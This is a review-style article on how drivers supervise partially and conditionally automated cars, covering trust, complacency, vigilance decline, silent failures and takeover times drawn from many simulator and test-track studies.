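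Aerossurance describes a similar case on a British railway in 2015, drawn from an official investigation. A team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and came to no harm. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor.

Looking away may be worth the risk for the driver in the example, depending on how bad a missed failure is likely to be. But other people on the road share the risk and get none of the free time, so looking away can make sense for each driver and still be bad for everyone together.

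The example assumes that failures start at random moments, unrelated to where the driver is looking. If the automation fails mostly in difficult places, and drivers watch more closely there, they will miss fewer than 35% of failures. The example also assumes that anyone looking at the road notices a failure immediately and responds correctly. Drivers can look and still fail to notice, which would raise the number of misses, but a driver who feels the car lurch might look up early, which would lower it. The example also treats all drivers as identical and their glances as perfectly regular. Only looks away of more than 3 seconds matter here, so people who occasionally look away for a long time could account for most of the missed failures.

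Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, proposed replacing the label of complacency with two more specific explanations: some people do not perceive a risk, and others perceive it but accept it. Information about failures across the fleet might change the behaviour of a driver who thinks the car never fails, but it would do little for one who already knows the risk and would still rather watch a film.

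### Trust built by exposure

Trust in automation is the belief that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A driver who trusts the system too much may stop watching, while one who trusts it too little may leave useful automation switched off.

People's trust in a self-driving car rises within minutes, but when failures are rare, a driver's own experience is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust the car. If failures happen at a steady average rate, a driver would need about 3,000 hours without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. At an hour a day, that would take more than eight years.

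Researchers measured this in a 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. They recruited 55 drivers who had never used partial automation and gave each one of three short briefings. The drivers tried the automation on a practice stretch, then supervised it for 15 minutes in a moving simulator with a 360-degree view, on a motorway at about 80 km/h. The researchers told them to monitor the system and be ready to take over. At the end, the car in front braked harder than the automation could, and their own car issued a takeover request.

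The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at four points. After the emergency, they also rated how much they had been thinking about things other than driving, compared with driving manually, from 0 (no more than usual) to 100 (never thought about driving). Takeover time ran from the request to the first input strong enough to switch the automation off.

| Measure | Basic briefing (20 drivers) | How the system works (15 drivers) | What its limits are (20 drivers) |
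|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the briefing | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| Trust after the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Trust after the practice stretch | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Trust after the emergency | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Mind-wandering | 27.5 | 28.7 | 38.8 |
| Median takeover time | 2.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Across all 55 drivers, average trust rose from 54 to 58 after the briefing and to 69 after the practice stretch, then was 68 after the main drive. Most of the increase therefore came from the brief, uneventful practice stretch. Trust didn't rise further after the main drive, perhaps because that drive ended in an emergency. It stayed well above its starting level, although the drivers had just seen the automation reach its limit.

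Drivers whose trust rose more reported more mind-wandering. The correlation was weak (0.30), so differences in trust growth account for about 9% of the variation in mind-wandering. The influence could run in either direction, since drivers who let their minds wander and came to no harm might have come to trust the car more.

The experiment is weaker evidence that attention falls as trust rises. The researchers asked about mind-wandering only once and analysed where drivers looked during a single 24-second period, when another car cut in, so they could not tell whether attention had declined over the trip. Drivers who scanned the road in a more orderly way reported less mind-wandering, but they did not take over sooner.

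Trust can also fall. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each completed four drives of about five minutes in a simulator with conditional automation. On every drive, the car began following the vehicle in front too closely, and on half of the drives no warning appeared when the gap became dangerous. Participants trusted automated driving significantly less after the four drives than before. During the experiment, the presence or absence of a warning affected their trust more than the amount of traffic did.

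This fits the Nottingham study, where drivers still trusted the car after it had warned them of a fog emergency. If drivers judge automation mainly by whether it warns them, a car that gives clear alarms for many problems could leave them with trust that is well calibrated for those problems but too high for silent failures.

### Boredom and low workload

A driver can also stop paying attention without having decided that the car is reliable. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton (2002) proposed malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. If they are right, automation could harm performance by making an already manageable job too easy, and even a driver who watched the road throughout might struggle when demand suddenly rises.

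Complacency and low workload therefore need different remedies. Telling drivers that the car sometimes fails gives them a reason to watch, but it does not make watching less dull. Giving them something to do might keep them alert, though some activities, such as watching a film, also take their eyes off the road.

The experiments so far do not separate boredom from trust very well. The drivers in Japan had no side task, yet their average mind-wandering score was about 32 out of 100. Their trust had risen by then, but they had also spent a quarter of an hour in an undemanding simulator. A better test would vary boredom and trust separately, for example by comparing dull and busy drives in cars with the same record of failures.

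### How the system is introduced and named

Most drivers learn to use partial automation by trial and error or from brochures and manuals, and only a minority get any instruction from a dealer. The Japanese experiment used three briefings to test whether five minutes of explanation would help. All three told drivers that they had to supervise, and the basic one added little else. Another explained how the cameras detect vehicles and why poor images make the system less accurate. The third focused on conditions in which the system stops working well, such as rain or fog.

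The briefings made no significant difference to how trust developed, how much drivers' minds wandered or how they scanned the road. The researchers had expected the briefing about limits to work best, because it gave drivers a reason to keep watching. Drivers who had learned how the system worked looked longer at its status display. They also took over sooner than drivers who had heard about its limits, but not significantly sooner than those with the basic briefing.

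The researchers suggested that drivers who had heard about rain and fog may have waited for bad weather, which never came. This is plausible, but the groups were small and differed in other ways. On average, drivers in the group that learned how the system worked were 37 years old and drove about 7,400 km a year, compared with 44 years and 14,900 km in the group that learned about its limits. These differences could explain some of the gap in takeover time.

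All three briefings also mentioned that the car would alert drivers when they needed to take over. That was true in this experiment, but partial automation can fail without warning. A driver who remembers only the mention of an alert may conclude that it is safe to wait for one, as some drivers in the 2009 Leeds experiment may have done.

Even people who never read the manual see a product's name. Tesla sells partial automation as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, names that *What were they thinking?*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison article about research on trust, calls "provocative". A misleading name could matter because drivers cannot tell from the feel of the car whether they may look away. But none of the experiments described here varied the name while keeping the car the same, so they cannot show how much a name changes what people do, compared with a few weeks of using the car.

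### Differences between people

Some people may be more inclined to complacency than others. Psychologists measure this tendency with questionnaires and distinguish it from trust in a particular system. In one laboratory experiment, 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system, managed fuel and did a tracking task in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire monitored the system less well than those who scored low. Complacency scores also correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71).

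The high scorers also did worse on the tracking task, which they performed by hand. If complacency only meant relying too much on automation, it should not have affected a manual task. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how easily people get distracted.

Cai and colleagues asked drivers at the end to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7, then compared the ratings with where the drivers had looked. During automated driving, those with more trust tended to look longer at the tablet and took longer to first check the central mirror. Trust had no significant relationship with how long people looked at the outside scene. The researchers tested 78 relationships and found eight that were statistically significant. About four would be expected by chance, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of the eight.

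People can trust an automated car and still want to be able to take control. Before the drives in Correa-Jullian and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants agreed at least slightly that they would feel safe in an automated car, but 98% wanted to be able to intervene. Participants were aged 19 to 39, so older drivers may feel differently.

Other drivers take control before the car asks. Zhang, Mehta and McDonald at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied this in a simulator, during events in which the automation was supposed to avoid a crash. They asked drivers about their trust, tracked their eyes and estimated their brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. According to UW-Madison, drivers who took over reported less trust and looked more at the control for switching the automation off. They also had lower activity in four brain regions, including some involved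 in vision and planning movements. The researchers could not use the gaze and brain data to predict who would take over.

These drivers were not complacent, but they may not have been supervising well either. Someone who keeps looking at the off switch has less time to look at the road, and taking the wheel from a car that is already avoiding a crash could make things worse. But if the car was about to fail, taking the wheel is what the driver of a partially automated car is supposed to do. We can't tell from a low trust rating whether a driver was just nervous or had correctly seen that something was wrong.

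## Do drivers who keep watching notice when the automation fails?

Drivers who keep watching often notice when the automation fails, but not reliably. In several experiments, people with no phone or film to distract them overlooked hazards that the car could not detect. Others saw an obstacle in their lane and waited for the car to avoid it, which it failed to do.

In a silent failure, the car keeps steering and gives no warning that something is wrong. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) that such failures are probably more common under partial automation than failures with a takeover request, yet researchers have mostly studied takeovers after a warning.

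*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers busy with a side task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often when a simulated car's lane keeping failed without warning. This is unsurprising, but it is less obvious how well drivers do when supervising is their only job.

### Forty minutes of watching

Even a driver who never looks away could get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions that researchers have linked to this effect, including long periods on the task, too little stimulation and very few events that matter. Drivers supervising automation on a quiet motorway face all of these conditions.

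Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some blame the boredom and low workload described above (underload). Others think that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover (overload), in which case drivers need less to do.

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the decrement occurs in a simulated automated car. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions, which the car's automation could not detect, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. As the drive went on, they noticed far fewer of these vehicles and reacted more slowly to those they noticed. They also found the task demanding and stressful. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports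 that detection fell by 30% between the beginning and the end of the drive.

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was about 20. They took away the drivers' phones and watches and did not tell them how long the drive would last. The car travelled at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. Each stopped vehicle came into view about 53 metres ahead and vanished a third of a second later. Roughly one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the rest were harmless.

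The drive had four versions, with 15 people in each. A stopped vehicle appeared every two or four seconds, either alternating between the left and right of the road or on a random side. Detection fell by 6% in the easiest version and by 20% in the hardest between the first ten minutes and the last. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers caught close to 88% of the hazards at best, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).

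Drivers caught significantly more hazards in the first ten minutes than in any later period, but the later periods did not differ significantly from one another. On this task, attention declined well before Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

Some of the fall in detection may have occurred because drivers became less ready to press the button, since they also pressed it less often for harmless vehicles as time went on. Hazards had been almost twice as common in the practice drive, so people may have started by pressing too readily and then adjusted. The researchers therefore calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells dangerous vehicles from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they press. Sensitivity also fell, but less markedly than detection. Drivers did get worse at telling the vehicles apart, though the detection figures alone probably exaggerate the decline.

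#### Overload or boredom?

Drivers caught fewer hazards when vehicles came more often or on an unpredictable side, so the researchers concluded that overload caused the decline over time. If so, the decline should be steeper in the harder versions of the task. It looked steeper, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that a busier watching task is harder, but weaker evidence about why drivers get worse at it over time.

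A driver who has to check a vehicle every few seconds is also much busier than someone supervising a car on an empty motorway. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, attribute the problem on motorways to monotony and too little to do. A simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, also points to passive monitoring as a cause. Both explanations could be right for different roads.

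Nobody drove manually in the first two experiments, so they could not show that automation made the decline worse. People who drive manually for 40 minutes may also become less alert. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* and found that vigilance declined more during automated driving.

These tasks were very different from ordinary driving. Participants didn't have to steer or brake, and the hazards were hard to see even for someone staring at them. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks overlapped little with those in classic studies of the vigilance decrement. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and on-road experiments. The Greenlee experiments suggest that detection gets worse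 with time, but they don't show how many stopped lorries or lost lane markings a driver would miss on a real motorway.

### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 drivers in a real car on a Swedish test track. All of them worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled vehicle for 30 minutes, mostly at 70 km/h, and kept its lane and distance almost perfectly. The vehicle in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to act. The object had also been visible across a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it, until the vehicle in front hid it again.

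In the first of the three experiments, drivers got no reminders. The researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but asked them to supervise it and not to use their phones. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds, while the driver gazed at the middle of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. The test car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody could hit the inflatable car, but only six drivers steered to avoid it.

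In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or warn the driver. The researchers added instructions and reminders, which became more thorough from one experiment to the next.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 (31%) |
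| Third, first half | 30 | Half-hour class with videos, including obstacles the car would not detect | To look at the road | 7 (23%) |
| Third, second half | 30 | The same class | To look at the road and keep hands on the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The car displayed a message when the driver looked away for too long. In the second experiment, a single look away of more than 3.4 seconds triggered the message, and after 7 seconds the car also slowed gently. The third experiment added sounds and, for half of the drivers, a message after 5 seconds with their hands off the wheel.

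The reminders got drivers to watch the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders had their eyes on the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers in the last two experiments (28%) hit the bag or the inflatable car.

With so few drivers, the share among similar drivers could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. The differences between the rows of the table were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that the hands-on-wheel reminder made things worse, and they don't rule out that the class helped a little.

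#### What the drivers said

In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Others said they had trusted the car or felt that it was in control. In the second experiment, two of the five who crashed had decided not to intervene. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking that the car would do it. The driver added that in a car known not to avoid such things, "you take the steering wheel and evade by yourself".

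Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. When asked why they had trusted the car, many of those who crashed said that it had driven well until then or that they expected it to handle the situation. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, and those who crashed may have reported high trust because it was an easy way to explain the crash.

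#### Looking and being ready to act

To avoid the object, a driver had to look towards it, notice it, realise that the car would not deal with it, and steer or brake in time. A camera can detect only the first step, and a steering-wheel sensor can detect only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Victor and colleagues argue that many of the drivers who crashed failed at the third step because they expected the car to act. A driver who waits a second or two to see whether the car will brake uses up much of the three seconds available.

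The second experiment gives the clearest evidence that drivers can watch the road and still crash. All five drivers who hit the bag had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. None of them had a hand on the wheel during the last 15 seconds, whereas all 11 who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel. Holding the wheel was not enough either, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the third experiment's hands-on-wheel group had their hands on it.

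Looking at the road still mattered, though. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Across the last two experiments, ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the vehicle in front swerved, although they had been facing it when it first became visible. Some of the crashes may therefore have begun with a failure to notice the object. Victor and colleagues thought it more likely that the drivers had made a wrong prediction, but they acknowledged that they had not tested this explanation.

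In the worked example above, a driver who looked away for 10 seconds at a time missed 35% of failures, assuming that anyone watching would respond correctly. If 28% of drivers who are watching fail to act, that driver would miss about 53% of failures, and a driver who never looks away would miss 28%. This is only an illustration, because the 28% comes from one kind of event on a test track.

Several features of the test may have raised the share of drivers who crashed. Two researchers rode in the car, the stationary car was visibly a balloon, and some drivers said that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove manually towards the same obstacle, so we do not know how many drivers would have hit it without automation. Still, 72% of the drivers avoided it, so this kind of supervision is possible, though not dependable.

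### Feeling aware but reacting late

Drivers may not know when their supervision has slipped. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) reports a simulator experiment by Nasser, Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia. Participants travelled about six kilometres with or without automation, rated their own situational awareness and responded to hazards. Some hazards gave a clue in advance, such as a car with its indicator on, while others were a surprise, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

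Drivers using automation rated their awareness higher than people driving by hand did, but travelled further before reacting to both kinds of hazard. Nasser attributed this to drivers paying less attention to the automation as their trust in it grows. Another possibility is that drivers felt well informed because they had more time to look around when they were not steering, and that nothing during the drive showed them they were slower to respond.

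Drivers who react late may still have seen the hazard in time and given the car a chance to respond, as some may have done on the Swedish test track. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured looking and acting separately. When a hazard developed, drivers using partial automation steered or braked later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. But they were not consistently slower to first look at the hazards. The only significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who never entered the road, and the researchers thought it might be due to chance. Most manual drivers acted before they had to, while drivers using automation tended to react once the danger had developed.

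If waiting for the car is part of the problem, showing drivers what the car has missed should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that projected information onto the view of the road. In some versions, boxes marked each vehicle and pedestrian the car had detected. In others, a green line showed its planned path. When the car failed without warning, a pedestrian might have no box, or the line might run straight through a hazard. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the line increased their trust the most. The researchers' analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation.

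### Failures that leave nothing to see

Whether drivers notice a failure may depend as much on how obvious it is as on how closely they are watching. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments at the University of Southampton in which drivers, mostly students, had to step in about once every three minutes. The information sheet warned them that the automation might fail or switch off. They also pressed buttons when shapes beside the road view changed, but the researchers told them that driving came first.

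In the first experiment, 24 people made four drives through a town, each lasting about 12 minutes. They drove manually on one drive. On the others, the car controlled steering at junctions, steering and speed at junctions, or steering and speed throughout. On the two drives with automated speed, the automation twice slowed the car to 11 km/h as it approached a red light and then switched off without warning. Unless the driver braked, the car rolled through the light.

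When the car controlled everything throughout, eight of the 24 drivers ran a red light. When it controlled steering and speed only at junctions, ten did. Two of those ten ran the light at both failures, so drivers missed 12 of the 48 failures (25%) in this condition. On the manual drive, four drivers ran at least one red light, although they could have done so at any of the 12 junctions.

The same drivers did much better when a pedestrian or a dog walked into the road. The fully automated system again switched off silently, but all 24 avoided a collision, and on average they braked about as early as they did when driving manually.

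A pedestrian in the road attracts attention however the car is behaving. At the lights, the car had already slowed as it should, and the driver had to notice that it was not going to stop. At 11 km/h, drivers had roughly four to six seconds to notice this, longer than on the Swedish test track. But rolling slowly through a red light in a simulator does not feel dangerous. The researchers also had not let drivers override the automation while it was on, which may have discouraged them from trying the brake.

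The second experiment, with 27 people, tested automated steering and automated speed separately and together. When the vehicle in front braked hard and the automation switched off, drivers whose car had been controlling both braked after an average of 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds in manual driving. None of them crashed. Manual drivers had been following almost twice as far behind, though, so they did not need to brake as soon. All five collisions happened when the car had been controlling the speed while the driver steered.

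After the drives, 17 of the 27 drivers wrote that full automation had made them complacent or distracted, although all of them had stopped in time. At Macquarie, drivers felt more aware but reacted later. These results give little reason to rely on drivers' own judgement of how well they are supervising.

### Are the staged failures too frequent?

Hazards came every 38 or 75 seconds in the second Greenlee experiment, and every few minutes at Southampton. Partial automation on real roads fails much less often. In 2019, Corcoran and colleagues found that drivers needed to interact with one advanced system only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. The detection rates from these experiments do not carry over directly to drivers who have had no trouble all week, because the people in the experiments could expect it every minute or so.

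People usually detect rarer events less well, so drivers on real roads won't necessarily do better than those in experiments. In a 2022 study, people watched short dashboard-camera clips and missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. At 1%, they missed an even larger share. The effect persisted when they could correct their answers, and briefing them beforehand did little to help. They were judging clips rather than supervising a car, but the result suggests that experiments with frequent failures overstate how well drivers would detect rare ones.

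The second Greenlee experiment does not contradict this, even though drivers caught fewer hazards in the versions where hazards came more often. The proportion of vehicles that were dangerous was the same in every version, but in the faster ones drivers had to check twice as many harmless vehicles in the same time. This made the task harder, while each vehicle was still just as likely to be a hazard.

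De Winter and colleagues also thought that frequent failures had kept their drivers alert. They contrasted their results with earlier studies in which a single failure surprised people. In one of these, by Flemisch and colleagues in 2008, the automation failed just before a bend and every participant left the road, but all of them were doing a task on an in-car screen at the time. The Southampton experiments differed from this study in both the drivers' attention and the rarity of failures, so the comparison cannot show how much rarity mattered.

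One earlier failure also doesn't seem to be enough to make drivers wary. In the second test-track experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

Staged failures differ from real ones in visibility as well as frequency. A lorry stopped on a clear motorway is visible for much longer than a third of a second, so drivers should notice it more often than they noticed the vehicles in the fog. The test-track experiments come closer to real driving, with one or two failures in half an hour and an obstacle in plain view. But an owner's car may drive smoothly for months before its first silent failure.

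## How well do drivers take back control when asked?

Most drivers respond within a few seconds of a takeover request, but some take far longer, and many drive unsteadily at first. Drivers who get a request don't have to discover for themselves that something is wrong, which is the hardest part of handling a silent failure, but they still have to stop what they are doing and take control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 94 metres in 3 seconds, 313 metres in 10 seconds and nearly 1.9 kilometres in a minute.

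### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine under conditional automation when the car issues a takeover request. The driver has to notice the signal, recognise what it means and put the magazine down, then look at the road, take hold of the wheel and move a foot to the pedals. To choose what to do, the driver must also work out where the other vehicles are and why the car issued the request. The driver then brakes or steers, and usually has to make further corrections before the car is back at a steady speed in the middle of a lane.

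Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while looking up. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe separate measures for when the driver's gaze first moves, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. Takeover time usually means the time until the driver intervenes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%.

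Liang and colleagues left out the time at which drivers put their hands back on the wheel, partly because two earlier studies had found that it varied little between situations. The movement seems to be largely a reflex, so a driver can be holding the wheel before knowing what to do.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. Liang and colleagues give the overall average as 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 85 metres. The averages for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

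Much of this range comes from what experimenters asked drivers to do. In De Winter and colleagues' study, drivers braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within experiments, looked for patterns across all the studies, and then combined both approaches in a statistical model. All three methods gave the same main results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They also took over sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than when given only a visual signal or no signal. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

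The comparisons within experiments are good evidence of what speeds drivers up or slows them down, because the researchers held everything else constant. The overall average is less useful because Zhang and colleagues gave a study of 20 people the same weight as one of more than 100, and included drivers who responded to an event on the road without a takeover request. The result for earlier takeovers also suggests that frequent requests, like frequent staged failures, make drivers perform better in experiments than they would on the road.

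An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, cautioned that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the meta-analysis's pooled averages, and that collisions happen in the slowest takeovers. Most takeovers are fairly quick, but a few take much longer. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, so anything that delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

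Takeovers in real cars can be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from Favarò and colleagues' figures on 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. Many of those cases probably involved test drivers who were watching for problems, so the average does not measure how quickly someone would look up from a film.

### Urgent requests and unhurried ones

Most experiments measure how fast people can take over in an emergency, but in ordinary use many requests would come well in advance, for example before a motorway exit. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) reports a University of Southampton experiment, published with Neville Stanton, that measured how long people take when they don't have to hurry.

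Twenty-six people sat in a fixed-base Jaguar simulator while it drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. On one drive they read *National Geographic* whenever the car was in control, and on another they had nothing to read. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a computer-generated voice either asked them to resume control or told them that automation was available. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe. Eriksson compared the results with average takeover times from earlier papers, most of which had given drivers short notice.

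| Takeover time | Nothing to read | Reading | Averages in earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Median | 4.6 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Longest | 25.8 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

The typical driver who was reading travelled about 190 metres before taking over. The driver who was slowest to take over travelled more than 800 metres and had nothing to read, so side tasks don't explain every slow response. That driver may have been waiting until it felt safe, as the researchers had asked.

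These unhurried times reflect both drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so, a distinction Zhang and colleagues make, so they don't measure how long drivers need. But urgency can only speed drivers up so much. In a study by Payre and colleagues that Eriksson reviewed, drivers took an average of 8.7 and 6.8 seconds to respond to two requests that gave them 30 seconds. When they had only 2 seconds, they took 4.3 seconds, more than twice the time available.

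Stanton argued in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should accommodate "the full range of response times" instead of relying on the mean or median. If a car gave drivers the median time to take over, half of them would not be ready when that time ran out.

### Why a quick response can still be a poor takeover

Researchers measure takeover quality as well as takeover time, because a quick response can still be the wrong one. A driver who brakes hard after one second may have had no reason to brake, or may have been about to be hit from behind. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after the request. Researchers assess it by looking at how hard the driver brakes and steers, how well the car keeps to its lane, and how close it comes to a collision.

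Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in the literature and no agreed way to combine them. Some conflict with each other. Braking hard leaves more room in front of the car, for example, but it is uncomfortable and gives the driver behind less time to react.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what drivers feel able to handle and how demanding they find the situation. But the drivers gave their ratings after each takeover, so some may have rated the situation as demanding because the takeover had gone badly.

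Sensors that check whether a driver is ready have a similar limitation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. They built a computer model of a driver's first seconds back in control, in which the driver misjudges distances, overreacts to fast-approaching objects, and acts a moment after deciding to. The model updated its estimates of these limitations from what each driver did. In a test with 41 people, it predicted hazardous takeovers earlier than versions that did not update. A car might use such predictions to help a driver who is about to steer badly.

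#### How long the car takes to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator study at Leeds in which the automation switched off either at regular intervals or depending on how long the driver had been looking away from the road. According to Eriksson, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, from a British driverless car project, reports that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 70 mph, a car travels 1.1 to 1.25 kilometres in that time.

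Eriksson points out that these drivers got no advance request to take over, which may explain why they were so slow to resume control. Some of the 35 to 40 seconds may therefore have passed before they were actually steering. A car can also wander a little within its lane without endangering anyone, so drivers were not necessarily unsafe for the whole kilometre. Still, the result suggests that a driver can take some time to drive normally after resuming control.

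A later University of Nottingham study, *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?* (Large, Harvey and Burnett, 2024), recorded the first ten seconds in detail. Seventeen drivers made three simulated trips with a front-seat passenger, using conditional automation on the motorway. The researchers analysed how 14 of them drove after taking over on the first trip.

The drivers first used a control after 2.1 seconds on average, and all of them used the accelerator first. The cars stayed in the middle of the lane for about three seconds, then strayed by up to about 1.5 metres in either direction. Two crossed the edge of the lane. The cars may have stayed central at first only because nobody had started steering yet, so those three seconds may not be a sign of good driving.

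The earlier five-day Nottingham study found the opposite on its first day, when cars drifted furthest in the first three seconds. The two studies used different simulation software, which could explain the difference. In both, drivers were still unsteady after ten seconds, but the exact distances may not apply to a real car. The University of Nottingham's *Having a passenger present could improve safety for drivers in semi-autonomous cars* (2024) reports that the researchers also suspected some drivers of exaggerating their steering and pedal movements to show the passenger that they were now in control.

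### What side tasks change

Side tasks delay drivers most when they occupy the hands or eyes. Drivers in Eriksson's study took about 1.5 seconds longer to take over when they were reading a magazine, partly because they had to put it down. A phone conversation seems to matter less. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers in light traffic took over after 2.58 seconds without a conversation and 2.76 seconds with one. Heavy traffic delayed them more than the conversation did, raising those times to 3.52 and 3.66 seconds.

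Louw and colleagues tested what reading adds to the effect of automation. Sixteen people aged 19 to 26 used a desktop simulator in which the car travelled at 67 mph. In each trial, they spent a minute driving by hand, watching the road while the car drove, or reading aloud from an iPad while the car drove. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead. In the automated trials, the automation beeped and switched off at that moment, and the driver had to change lanes.

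Drivers began steering significantly later after automation than in manual driving, whether they had been reading or watching. They then changed lanes more sharply, with higher sideways acceleration. The total time to reach the next lane did not differ significantly, so drivers may have made up for starting late by steering harder. Nobody crashed. Measuring only collisions, or only the time taken to change lanes, would have missed most of the effect.

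Louw and colleagues concluded that whether the driver had been physically controlling the car mattered most. This is plausible because sideways acceleration did not differ significantly between readers and watchers. But only the manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel, so part of the delay could be the time the others needed to reach it. Each person also completed 13 trials and could learn what was coming. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reading.

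#### Rest, work and video

Drivers may take back control less well after resting with their eyes closed than after working or watching videos. In a 2023 Australian study described in RMIT University's *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows*, people wrote business emails, watched videos or rested with their eyes closed while a simulated car drove itself. After 5 or 30 minutes, they had to take over in an emergency. All three activities made the takeover worse, but resting had the greatest effect, followed by writing emails and then watching videos. Drivers did worse after 30 minutes than after 5.

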